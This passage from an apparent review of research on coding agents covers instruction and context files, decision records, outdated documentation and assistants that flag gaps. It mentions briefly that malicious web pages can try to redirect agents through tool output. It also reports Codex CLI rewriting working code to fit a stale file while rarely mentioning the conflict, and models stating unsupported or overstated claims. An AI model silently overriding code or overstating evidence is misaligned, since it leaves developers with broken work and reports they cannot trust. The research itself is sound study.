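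Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code introduces such files with a general statement that they override default behaviour. Codex CLI doesn't, but it followed the file even more often. Agents therefore don't always need to be told that a written rule takes priority over existing code in order to follow it.

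But telling agents which source takes priority can reverse the result. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the code whenever it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. In Zhu and colleagues' second stage, the request to follow existing conventions may have worked similarly.

Xu and Wu attribute the strength of written rules to how agents receive them. The agent's software gives the instruction file to the model as an instruction, but the model sees code only as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page can't redirect an agent. The explanation is plausible, but Xu and Wu did not test whether the same rule has less effect when the model receives it as tool output instead of as an instruction.

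Agents may follow a written rule even when it makes the code worse. Mohammadi and colleagues placed a written standard in a project whose code contradicted it, and agents followed the standard on every contested choice in all 39 trials. In some of these trials the standard required the worse practice, such as storing money as fractions that can produce rounding errors, so the agents weren't just choosing what they considered good code.

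### Tests in open-source repositories

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in four open-source repositories written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They first edited the existing endpoints so that each group handled errors in a chosen way. All 945 working implementations that the researchers could classify followed the code for the same resource, whichever method that code used. The code for the sibling resource had no detectable effect.

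Agents followed existing code less reliably for response wrappers. They matched the local code in 355 of 417 working implementations (85%), but this figure includes 207 cases in which the existing code returned plain data, as the agents do by default. When the existing code wrapped its data, agents did the same in 148 of 210 cases (70%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 always used the wrapper in two of the repositories but never used it in 30 runs in the Go repository.

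The researchers then tested a written rule in the same repositories. The existing code returned plain data, while a rule in `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, instruction files that the agents load automatically, specified a wrapper. Success rose from 0 of 120 runs without the rule to 117 of 120 with it. Failure without the rule was expected, because plain data was both the existing pattern and the agents' default, but a single rule overrode both in nearly every run. All three failures with the rule came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one Python repository. In two of them the agent ignored the rule, and in the third it followed the rule but failed a test.

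In the original task manager, a rule in an instruction file worked as well as one in the request, with 60 successes out of 60 for each. The test could still have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

Agents follow rules less consistently in everyday projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared checkable instructions from context files with agents' commits in 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they never followed. A real context file may contain dozens of instructions, whereas Zhu and colleagues tested one at a time.

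### When a team doesn't want its old code copied

Existing code can keep an agent from using a generic default without anyone writing a document. But the code doesn't show whether the team would make the same choices again, so an agent that follows it can also repeat choices nobody wants to keep.

Suppose the web shop's order-service is older than ADR 7 and still has three scheduled jobs, written before the shop adopted RabbitMQ, that check PostgreSQL for new rows every minute. An agent asked to add order confirmations might well copy these jobs and write a fourth. The new job would pass its tests and match the surrounding code. It would follow a pattern particular to the shop, so it would not be generic output, but it would go against the team's decision.

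*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, in an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Codex copied existing patterns even when they were poor, and the team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote its preferences as short rules, added automated checks for some of them, and had background agents look for code that broke them. This is one team's account of its own product, with no comparison group. Still, an automated check has a clear advantage over a written rule, because it can catch a violation even when the agent ignores the rule.

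Sun and colleagues measured the harm from bad precedents more directly. In tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents wrote working code without the targeted security flaw 35 percentage points less often, on average, when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. When three of the agents were asked to review their own flawed code, they identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. When asked to explain it instead, they answered in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code. Like the models that ranked C++ first for a trading platform but wrote it in Python, these agents often did not apply knowledge they showed when asked directly.

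A general warning to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. In the web application tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure examples. Agents apparently became less willing to copy anything, instead of learning which examples to avoid. A team can avoid this side effect by stating which pattern to keep and which to replace.

### What the results suggest about decision records

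The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did both things Nygard wanted decision records to prevent. They copied an option without knowing why the earlier code used it, then abandoned it without knowing why a rule required the change. This did no harm because the options were equally good and neither choice had a reason behind it.

In a real project, there may be a good reason for existing code to differ from a written rule. Suppose the shop stores order numbers as text because they are too long for JavaScript to store exactly as numbers. An agent that followed a new rule to use numeric identifiers could give customers the wrong order number. A decision record explaining the constraint could prevent this error if the agent read it and took it into account.

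No trial used a decision record, so the support for ADRs is indirect. The written rule resembled an ADR's "We will" sentence with a statement of priority added. Its success suggests that recording a decision can help an agent choose between old code and current intent. The trials provide no evidence about an ADR's context and consequences sections, which explain the decision.

Most instruction files lack those explanations. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) surveyed 22,854 GitHub repositories and found that 74.0% of the directives in their agent instructions gave no reason. According to Cognitect's article, recorded reasons should help a team notice when an old decision needs to change, because the team can see that the original circumstances no longer apply. None of these experiments tests whether agents use reasons in this way.

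ADR 7 might also need two additions to work like the rule in the experiment. It doesn't cover older code that works without RabbitMQ, so the first would be a sentence such as "Do not copy the remaining scheduled jobs." The second could be a line in the agent's instruction file that gives the location of accepted decisions and states that they take precedence over existing code. Zhu and colleagues put their rules in the request or in a file that the agent loads automatically, whereas an ADR usually sits in a documentation folder that the agent may never open. If Xu and Wu are right about tool output, an agent that opens the record may still give it less weight than an instruction.

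The difference in scale is harder to overcome. *Lore* (2026) points out that ADRs explain choices such as which database to use, but usually leave out implementation decisions such as how a function handles errors. Zhu and colleagues tested implementation decisions. An agent can follow the identifier rule by changing one expression, but following ADR 7 may involve several services, new failure handling and changes to deployment.

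Following larger rules may also make it harder to write working code. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of rules and examples, 238 of 240 runs passed the functional tests. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a controlled study in which the share of tests agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points as tasks added structural constraints, such as required layers or ways of accessing data.

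## Context files that do not help or are out of date

In the experiment on written rules, a single rule in an instruction file had the intended effect in 117 of 120 runs. Real context files also describe the project's folders, list the commands for building and testing it, and state many other conventions, some of which may no longer hold. Researchers have tested whether agents complete more tasks with such a file and whether its contents are true. Most of this evidence is about coding, but some is about the structure of whole systems.

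### The CTXBENCH experiment

The popular repositories in SWE-bench have no context files written by their developers. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) therefore built CTXBENCH, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories that have such files. They started with 5,694 pull requests and kept those with a testable change. Many had vague descriptions and no tests, so a coding agent wrote a detailed description and new tests for each task. The researchers reviewed all of them and loosened the tests for 25 tasks, for example where a test required the exact wording of an error message.

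Four agents attempted each task once with no context file, once with a file they had generated themselves, and once with the developers' own file, which averaged 641 words. The table shows the share of tasks in which every test passed:

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
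| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On 138 tasks, neither generated context files nor the developers' own files differed significantly from having no file (p = 0.37 and 0.21). That is too few tasks to rule out a gain of a few percentage points from a good file. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 percentage points (7% in relative terms, which is the figure the paper gives). On 300 SWE-bench tasks, generated files lowered the average success rate by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

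The increase in cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a CTXBENCH task by 23%, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. For GPT-5.2, the developers' files raised the cost per task from $0.38 to $0.54.

Much of the extra cost came from agents following the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. When the researchers removed the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, while its success rate barely changed.

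Descriptions of the code base were less useful. Eight of the 12 files written by developers included one, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file changed in the real fix with a context file as without one. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with a context file because it searched for that file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

In a further test, Gloaguen and colleagues generated the context files, deleted all the other documentation from the repositories, and ran three of the agents again. This time the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that a generated summary helps when it is the only documentation, but adds little when the agent can read the originals.

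The same seems to be true of code. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), written descriptions stopped helping once the agent could read the source. On 58 tasks, the agent solved 33 from the problem report alone, 30 with retrieved context and 29 with a short description of the code. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### An equivalence test with two agents

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that context files have no effect, since a small experiment can miss a real one. To check whether any effect is negligible, a researcher can run an equivalence test, which involves choosing a margin, such as 10 percentage points, and calculating the range of differences compatible with the data. Having a file and having none count as equivalent only if the whole range lies within the margin. If a file appeared to raise the success rate by 2 points,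 with a range from −5 to +9, the two would be equivalent within a margin of 10 points, but not within 5.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, applied this method to real tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried each task three times under each condition:

| Agent | No context | Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | Topic files to open on demand |
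|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri calculated the ranges by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. The differences between conditions stayed within 10 points for Claude Code and within 15 for Codex.

These bounds are weaker than they seem because the agents always passed or always failed most of the tasks, whatever context they had. Such tasks can't reveal an effect, but they narrow the calculated range. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri calls the bounds descriptive for this reason.

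Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. One task required a program to renew its login token before it expired. The agent instead wrote code that retried after a request had failed. The repository's AGENTS.md did not help, but a decision record that told developers to renew tokens in advance would have supplied the answer. Whether a failure counts as missing skill or missing knowledge therefore depends partly on what the team has written down.

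One warning in the AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler, did change how Claude Code worked. It states that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and its average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. These results come from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such reduction.

Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time, and suggests that the CTXBENCH results differed because the earlier study used Codex and CTXBENCH used Claude. But three of the four CTXBENCH agents were not Claude models. The contents of the files may explain more of the difference, since a warning about a slow test suite shortens a run, while an instruction to run more tests lengthens it.

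### How many claims are wrong

Neither experiment compared the contents of the context files with the code, but in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian did so for 3,602 files from 3,346 open-source projects. They checked two kinds of claim about architecture. A path claim names a folder or file, such as the folder that holds the database code. A dependency rule limits which parts of a system may import which others, for example by keeping server code out of the user interface.

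A program extracted 41,090 path claims by looking for paths formatted as code and for folder diagrams. It then searched the project for each path and could not find 5.3% of them. The researchers reviewed 180 of these missing paths by hand and judged 42% to be real errors. The rest were mostly examples, generated files or text that only looked like a path. The estimated error rate was therefore 0.053 × 0.42, or about 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for README files, which developers write for people.

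Checking dependency rules took more work. A keyword filter selected 1,645 sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 357 of them as rules and matched the parts of the project they named to real folders. About half were too vague to check. Ghimire's review of the rest yielded 184 separate rules, and a program compared each one with the project's import statements.

Ghimire confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. The true number is probably higher, because a review of 40 rules that had passed the check found five that the code broke. One project banned a JSON package from its business code, which already imported it 107 times. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file.

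Many of these rules probably describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has. Such rules can be useful to an agent writing new code if the file marks them as goals. One project did this for MUI, a library of interface components, with the rule "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it". Most files give no indication of which rules are goals.

Path claims also went out of date at different rates. The researchers measured this per 100 claim-months, where one claim followed for one month counts as one:

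| Kind of path claim | Became outdated, per 100 claim-months | Outdated claims later fixed |
|---|---|---|
| In sections about structure or architecture | 0.72 | 59% |
| In other sections | 1.53 | 64% |
| In folder diagrams | 0.70 | 55% |
| In running text or lists | 1.08 | 63% |

Paths outside the architecture sections went out of date about twice as fast as those inside them. The code later broke only four of the 133 dependency rules that held when they were written.

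Teams usually fixed an outdated path in the same commit that moved the code, or not at all. The unfixed paths had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Half of the paths that went out of date did so within 20 days. More may go out of date later, but the researchers followed each claim for a median of only 1.7 months, so they would have missed most slower changes.

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) found outdated references to functions, files or other code elements in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but only 230 of the 18,048 references they checked (1.3%) had gone out of date. The affected repositories had a median of one outdated reference each.

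### What a false line does

One false line can still do a lot of harm, because the agent reads it in every session. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents chose the better practice in 33% of decisions when they had no written standard, and in none when a standard required the worse practice. Deleting the wrong standard would therefore have been better than keeping it.

In the projects built by Xu and Wu, agents mostly followed outdated instructions in the context file over the code. Claude Code usually followed the file but mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

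*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) points out that both experiments used conventions, such as how to store money or print a message. An outdated command or path may do less harm than an outdated convention, because the agent gets an error when it tries to use the command or path, while code that follows the outdated convention still runs.

Even large, active projects have outdated lines in their context files. Xu and Wu found that an agent instruction file at Supabase, a database company, still listed React 18 as the dashboard's version for 13 days after the team had moved to React 19. In *Codified Context* (2026), a report on building a complex system with agents, outdated documents led agents at least twice to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring.

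### When a written architecture helped

Other experiments found clear benefits from architecture documents, but they measured different outcomes. In *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026), a model built an agent application from its requirements, with and without an architecture document. With the document, the code conformed substantially better to the intended architecture. Adding a written implementation plan further improved the code's modularity and how well its main function worked.

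The comparison in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* tested the format of the description as well. Canedo, its author, designed a task-management system whose services could communicate only through an event bus, a component that passes messages between them. He described this architecture in five formats:

- ordinary prose
- Mermaid diagrams, which a program draws from text, with numbered constraints and decision records
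- OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web interfaces, combined with diagrams and constraints
- C4, which describes a system at several levels of detail
- TypeScript interfaces with rules about imports

Six models each built the system three times from each description, which made 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the code from 1 to 10:

| Model | Prose | Best format | Gap between best and worst format |
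|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | Mermaid, 8.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | TypeScript, 7.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | Mermaid, 6.92 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | OpenAPI, 7.25 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | C4, 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | OpenAPI, 6.92 | 2.42 |

Format barely affected Sonnet 4.6 but considerably affected several weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the required interface routes when given prose and all of them when given TypeScript interfaces. No format was best for every model. The paper concludes that every structured format beat prose on the weaker models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 4.50 with TypeScript interfaces, its worst result. With three trials per combination, single scores like this could be due to chance.

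Having a description mattered more than its format, since Sonnet 4.6 scored only 5.08 in the baseline without one. None of the three baseline systems had an event bus, the central component, yet a separate automatic check of the architecture still gave them 96.8%, against 100% with the prose description. The check can apparently miss such an omission, so its high scores elsewhere in the experiment are weak evidence of good architecture.

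Of these experiments, this one also came closest to giving a coding agent decision records. In the best trials with the Mermaid description, comments in the generated code referred to the records. But Canedo did not test the same description without them, so their separate effect is unknown.

Evidence from real projects also supports giving agents written instructions. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compared repositories that had adopted coding agents. Development sped up everywhere, but almost all of the decline in quality occurred in repositories with no committed instructions for agents. Teams that write such instructions may also be more disciplined in other ways, which could explain some or all of the difference.

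### Why the results differ

The experiments that found no benefit measured only whether code passed tests, while Canedo and Cervantes and colleagues also measured how well it fitted an architecture. Code can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a Kafka pipeline in the web shop could pass every test and so count as a success in CTXBENCH. Fitting the architecture can also make the tests harder to pass, as in the study where adding structural constraints lowered agents' test results.

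The projects also differed in how much information they already contained. Canedo's agents started with an empty folder, so they couldn't learn the architecture from existing code, while the CTXBENCH agents had an average of more than 3,000 files to read.

A second example from the web shop shows how this applies to individual lines. Suppose the company now runs a hosted message queue, and the team has decided to use it:

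```
ADR 7: RabbitMQ for all messaging
Status: Superseded by ADR 16

ADR 16: Hosted queue for all new messaging
Status: Accepted. Supersedes ADR 7.
Decision: We will send all new kinds of message through the
hosted queue. Stock updates stay on RabbitMQ until we move them.
```

The team updated the status of ADR 7 but forgot its AGENTS.md file. An agent that has to add order confirmations reads these four lines:

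| Line in AGENTS.md | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "The order code is in `services/orders/`." | Adds a little cost, because the agent can see this for itself |
| "The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Test only the service you changed." | Saves time, because the code doesn't show this before the agent runs the suite |
| "Do not copy the old scheduled jobs." | Steers the agent away from a pattern that the code suggests |
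| "Send all messages through RabbitMQ." | Leads the agent to the broker that the team is leaving |

The last line is the hardest to recognise as out of date. New code that follows it would pass its tests because RabbitMQ still runs, and a name check would pass because the catalogue still lists RabbitMQ. Comparing the line with the existing code wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the stock updates still use RabbitMQ. Only ADR 16 contains the current decision. The team could reduce the risk by having AGENTS.md link to the accepted records instead of repeating them, though the agent would then have to open the right one.

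Replacing a decision can also leave other records out of date. Suppose ADR 9 tells developers to put failed e-mails in a special RabbitMQ queue. Its status is still "Accepted", but it makes little sense for messages in the hosted queue. Sandulu and colleagues looked for such outdated records among the decisions that depended on 66 superseded records. They found only two or three, far below the target of 20 they had set in advance. One was an accepted record whose storage keys used a format that a later decision had replaced. Their search left out some dependent decisions, so there may be more.

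### Ways to keep files up to date

Dates and status fields are the easiest safeguards to add, but none of these experiments varied them to test whether agents notice. The ADR format also has no field for the scope of a decision, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes. In ADR 16, only the sentence about stock updates shows which messages the decision does not affect.

Researchers have tested automatic comparison of context files with the code more thoroughly. Treude and Baltes applied DOCER, an existing checker for README files, to context files without adapting it. It lists the code elements that a context file mentions and searches for each one in the current version of the project and in the version where the file first appeared. An element found only in the earlier version is outdated. The check needs only a standard text search, so a team can run it automatically on every change.

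All the checkers raised many false alarms:

| What the program flagged | Share of reviewed flags that were real errors |
|---|---|
| Code elements that had disappeared (DOCER) | 64% of 50 |
| Paths that it could not find | 42% of 180 |
| Dependency rules already broken when written | 65% of 51 |

A path check is much more accurate if it uses the project's history. In the sample, 30 of the 32 missing paths that had existed when someone wrote the claim were real errors, compared with only 31% of those that had never existed. Ignoring paths that had never existed would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss more than half of the real errors. A team could therefore check new paths when someone adds them, while that person can still say what they meant, and afterwards watch only for paths that disappear.

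Checking dependency rules early matters even more, since most of the broken rules were broken from the first day. Ghimire and Damian recommend that a checker also accept known exceptions, so that a team partway through a migration can state its goal without getting a warning for every old import. In one case they cite, a team ran its architecture check automatically and fixed the violations before each release. In another industrial study they cite, developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later.

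Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation and asked the agent to report every inconsistency it found. This works without a separate checker. With the added sentence, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, which would give a team a list of lines to correct. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and the share of runs that passed all their tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

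The sentence suits a project where the code is right and the file is out of date. In the web shop, it could do harm because the three scheduled jobs are existing code that the team doesn't want copied, and an agent told to trust the code might add a fourth. Xu and Wu separate descriptions of the code, which an agent can check against the code, from rules about what to do. A team could let the code override only the descriptions, and let its accepted decisions override both, but Xu and Wu did not test this combination.

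Automatic warnings about outdated documents might also help. *Codified Context* describes a program that runs at the start of each session and compares recent changes with a list of the files each document covers. The program warns the agent if code has changed but the document covering it has not. The paper doesn't measure how often the warnings are right or whether agents act on them. In the web shop, the program would miss the outdated RabbitMQ line because the team changed its decision before changing any code.

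## Assistants that ask questions and mark their assumptions

Even a team with accurate records and a complete catalogue doesn't write everything down. Neither ADR 7 nor the catalogue entry for mail-gateway gives the longest acceptable delay for an order confirmation, so no search will find it. A design assistant that needs this fact can ask the team, leave that part of the design open, or assume an answer and state the assumption. It can also guess without saying so, and the usual way of scoring tests rewards this.

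Developers in the Microsoft survey wanted design tools to ask about missing facts, but every question interrupts someone.

### When a question is worth the interruption

A simple calculation shows when each option makes sense. Let p be the chance that the assistant's guess is right and L the time lost to a wrong guess that nobody notices. Answering a question costs the developer Q. Reading a stated assumption costs R, and the reader catches a wrong one with probability d and corrects it in time K. The average costs are:

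- silent guess: (1 − p) · L
- stated assumption: R + (1 − p) · (d · K + (1 − d) · L)
- question: Q

Suppose that the web shop's assistant guesses right 90% of the time. A question costs 5 minutes, reading an assumption takes 1 minute, and the reader catches 90% of the wrong ones and corrects each in 5 minutes. The table gives all costs in minutes:

| Missing detail | Unnoticed wrong guess (L) | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
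|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a log message | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Number of retries for a failed message | 60 | 6 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Longest acceptable delay | 600 | 60 | 7.5 | 5 |

The assistant should ask about the delay, state its assumption about retries and simply choose the wording of the log message. If the developer doesn't know the answer either, marking the gap is better than asking, because the team can continue with the rest of the design while someone finds out from customer service.

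The calculation assumes that the assistant can tell when it is guessing. Models often fail at this, especially when a search has returned something relevant.

### Does the retrieved text contain the answer?

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish text that answers a question from text that is only about it. The supplied text is sufficient context if it supports a plausible, definite answer. ADR 7 is sufficient for "Which broker should we use?" but not for "How late may a confirmation arrive?"

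Context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, so a program can check sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. But an outdated line such as "Send all messages through RabbitMQ" also counts as sufficient, so the check can't replace a current status field.

Retrieved text made the models abstain less often. The share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined fell from 84.1% without it to 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is an improvement, because the text often contained the answer. When it didn't, the models still tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence.

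In the web shop, a search about delivery times might return the entry for mail-gateway, which shows that the service reads requests from RabbitMQ. RabbitMQ usually delivers messages quickly, so the assistant might cite the entry and write that customers will receive their confirmation e-mail within seconds. The citation is real and on topic, but mail-gateway could send its e-mails once an hour. The citation makes the assistant's guess look better supported than it would without one.

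A similarity search does not reveal this, because it always returns the closest passages, however poor they are. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes three ways in which relevant passages fall short. They can fail to address one part of the question, be on topic but not contain the answer, or contain only some of the facts that a reader has to combine.

Researchers told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" to questions that the documents didn't answer. Depending on the model, the models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 such questions, and they refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions that the documents did answer. All 12 were small or mid-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

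A similar instruction worked far better in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tested models on three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admission. The supplied text often covered only one or two of the parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and to admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

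Model size alone can't explain the difference between the two studies, because the Llama model is smaller than several that Chen and colleagues tested. Mohammadi designed each part of a question to need different knowledge, which may have made the gaps easier to see. The pilot also had only 30 cases.

Some answers still claimed more than their sources did, an error that is harder to notice. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Even with the instruction, a stricter AI judge found added or strengthened claims in 17% to 19% of the covered parts. A design assistant could make the same mistake with ADR 16 by turning "all new kinds of message" into "all messages", which would move the stock updates to the hosted queue too early.

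An instruction to abstain may also fail when the supplied text is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced correct answers in the supplied passages with plausible false ones. According to Mohammadi's summary, the instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

Another option is to check whether the context is sufficient before the model answers. Chen and colleagues built a small program that ranked sufficient text above insufficient text in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for a leading model asked directly. When the context was insufficient, the models in the 2024 study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, mostly from what they had learned in training, so always abstaining after a failed check would be too strict for general questions. It is probably a better rule for questions about a company's private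 facts, which a model is unlikely to know.

*CLADE* (2026) studies cases where the text narrows an answer without settling it. In such cases an assistant can take a middle course, such as naming the broker but leaving the queue name open, as in the web shop's grounded answer.

All of this research concerns question answering, where each question has a known answer. In a design task, the assistant first has to notice that a question needs answering.

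### A company workflow that marks its gaps

Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, describe a workflow for architecture documents at a large software organisation, where Klatt also worked. Between October and December 2025, they talked to six product owners and four architects about the existing documents. Five problems came up repeatedly:

- Keeping documents current took so much effort that people put it off.
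- Documents were scattered across wikis, repositories, file shares and personal drives.
- Teams used different templates, so readers couldn't predict what a document would cover.
- People judged a document by its author and age, but newcomers didn't know whose work to trust.
- Decisions stayed in conversations, e-mails and people's memories, and were easily lost at handovers.

The conversations were informal and unrecorded, so they are better evidence that these problems existed than of how common they were. In the workflow designed to address them, a coding agent writes the first draft:

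1. An architect collects the known requirements and background documents in a folder for the new feature.
2. The agent reads this folder, a catalogue of system elements, the existing system diagrams and a template.
3. It fills in every section of the template. For each design decision, it has to name at least one alternative and the reason for rejecting it.
4. Where it lacks information, it writes a visible `[TODO: ...]` marker. It also flags any element that it proposes to add to the catalogue.
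5. An automated review looks for unknown element names and unresolved markers.
6. The responsible architect and a chief architect or system owner review the draft and sign it.

The agent marks missing information and keeps working instead of stopping to ask questions. For the web shop, it might write "[TODO: longest acceptable delay for a confirmation]" and continue with the message format. The model has a written instruction to use these markers, but it can still fill a gap with a guess instead.

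To compare documents, the researchers used a rubric with four dimensions: completeness, consistency, traceability (whether a reader can follow decisions back to requirements and reasons) and maintainability. It has 12 criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Eight of them don't depend on the new tools, which makes them fair to older documents. The table shows the averages for those eight as percentages of the maximum:

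| | Written by hand (19 documents) | Partial use of new tools (13) | Generated by the agent (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 78 | 79 | 100 |
| Consistency | 55 | 51 | 93 |
| Traceability | 44 | 53 | 79 |
| Maintainability (self-containedness only) | 77 | 79 | 94 |
| Average per document | 57.9 | 62.7 | 88.8 |
| Standard deviation between documents | 19.2 | 21.0 | 3.8 |

Each of the 13 generated documents was a new version of an older one, so the two can be compared more closely. The new version scored higher in 11 cases, the same in one and lower in one, with a median improvement of 19 points. Scores also varied much less among the new versions, so readers had less reason to judge a document's structure by its author.

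The comparison favoured the agent in several ways. The researchers chose features whose folders still held the original inputs, so the agent had to organise known information instead of designing something new. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two main models behind the agent, scored each document once, and the generated documents were labelled as such. The gain also reflects the combined effects of the agent, the templates, the catalogue and the richer inputs.

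None of the 12 criteria measures whether the agent marked the right gaps or whether the design was sound. The results do include one clear gap that the agent couldn't fill, because it had no access to the company's issue tracker. Seven of the 13 documents scored zero for links to tickets.

### What the practitioners thought

In June 2026, Klatt and colleagues gave seven architects and six engineers about 30 minutes each to generate and review a document, then interviewed them. All 13 said they got a first draft faster, often by days or weeks. But one estimated that reading, understanding and correcting such a document would take at least a day.

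Seven participants trusted the new documents more than the old ones, two trusted them equally and four trusted them less. All four who trusted them less were using the workflow for the first time. Trust was highest where the agent drew on existing data and lower where it had to infer. This is a good reason to mark each inference, since one confidence score for a whole document would hide the difference.

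Eleven of the 13 participants rejected any use of a generated document that nobody had reviewed. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who found none lacked both time and knowledge of the feature. One participant warned that people may skip the review because the document looks professional. Readers can't use appearance to find the weak drafts when all of them look equally neat.

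Another participant felt no ownership of the result because "there was no input from my side". Questions might help, since a person who answers them contributes to the decision.

### Sdlicit: questions about each field of an ADR

In *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code*, Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis (2026) present Sdlicit, a tool they built to question engineers as they write. It first turns a client's brief into a statement of work, then guides the engineer through each decision record one field at a time. For every field, it checks whether the entry is adequate and compares it with earlier records.

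If something is missing, Sdlicit doesn't suggest a solution but asks a single question about a hidden assumption, a contradiction, a weak justification or a person the engineer hasn't considered. Suppose the web shop's engineer enters "We will publish a message as soon as a customer places an order." A useful question would be what should happen to the confirmation if RabbitMQ is down. The engineer's answer would become part of the record, where the next assistant could find it.

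The researchers switched the questioning off in all their experiments because it needs a person to answer. The results therefore concern the rest of the tool, which generated documents from a brief for a time-tracking app using GPT-5.4 nano:

| | Sdlicit (10 runs) | One prompt (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Links between documents | 87.4 | 15.8 |
| Different requirements mentioned | 46.9 | 7.5 |
| Requirements reflected in later documents | 54.3% | 40.6% |
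| Running time | 1,938 seconds | 68 seconds |

(The paper's abstract gives 85.6 links for Sdlicit.)

The difference in the third row is not statistically significant. Neither method left broken links, but the single prompt needed a filter to remove them. Without the filter, only about half of its links would have been valid. More links make a decision easier to trace but do not improve the decision itself.

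A second test compared Sdlicit's decisions with ten real ones from Microsoft's Semantic Kernel project. GPT-5.4 judged that four matched and that the other six differed but were justifiable. In eight of the ten cases, the alternatives that Sdlicit considered also differed from the team's. One would expect an assistant that lacks the team's unwritten reasons to make justifiable decisions that differ from the team's. The test can't show whether asking questions would have drawn out those reasons.

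### AssumptionMiner: listing what the model has already decided

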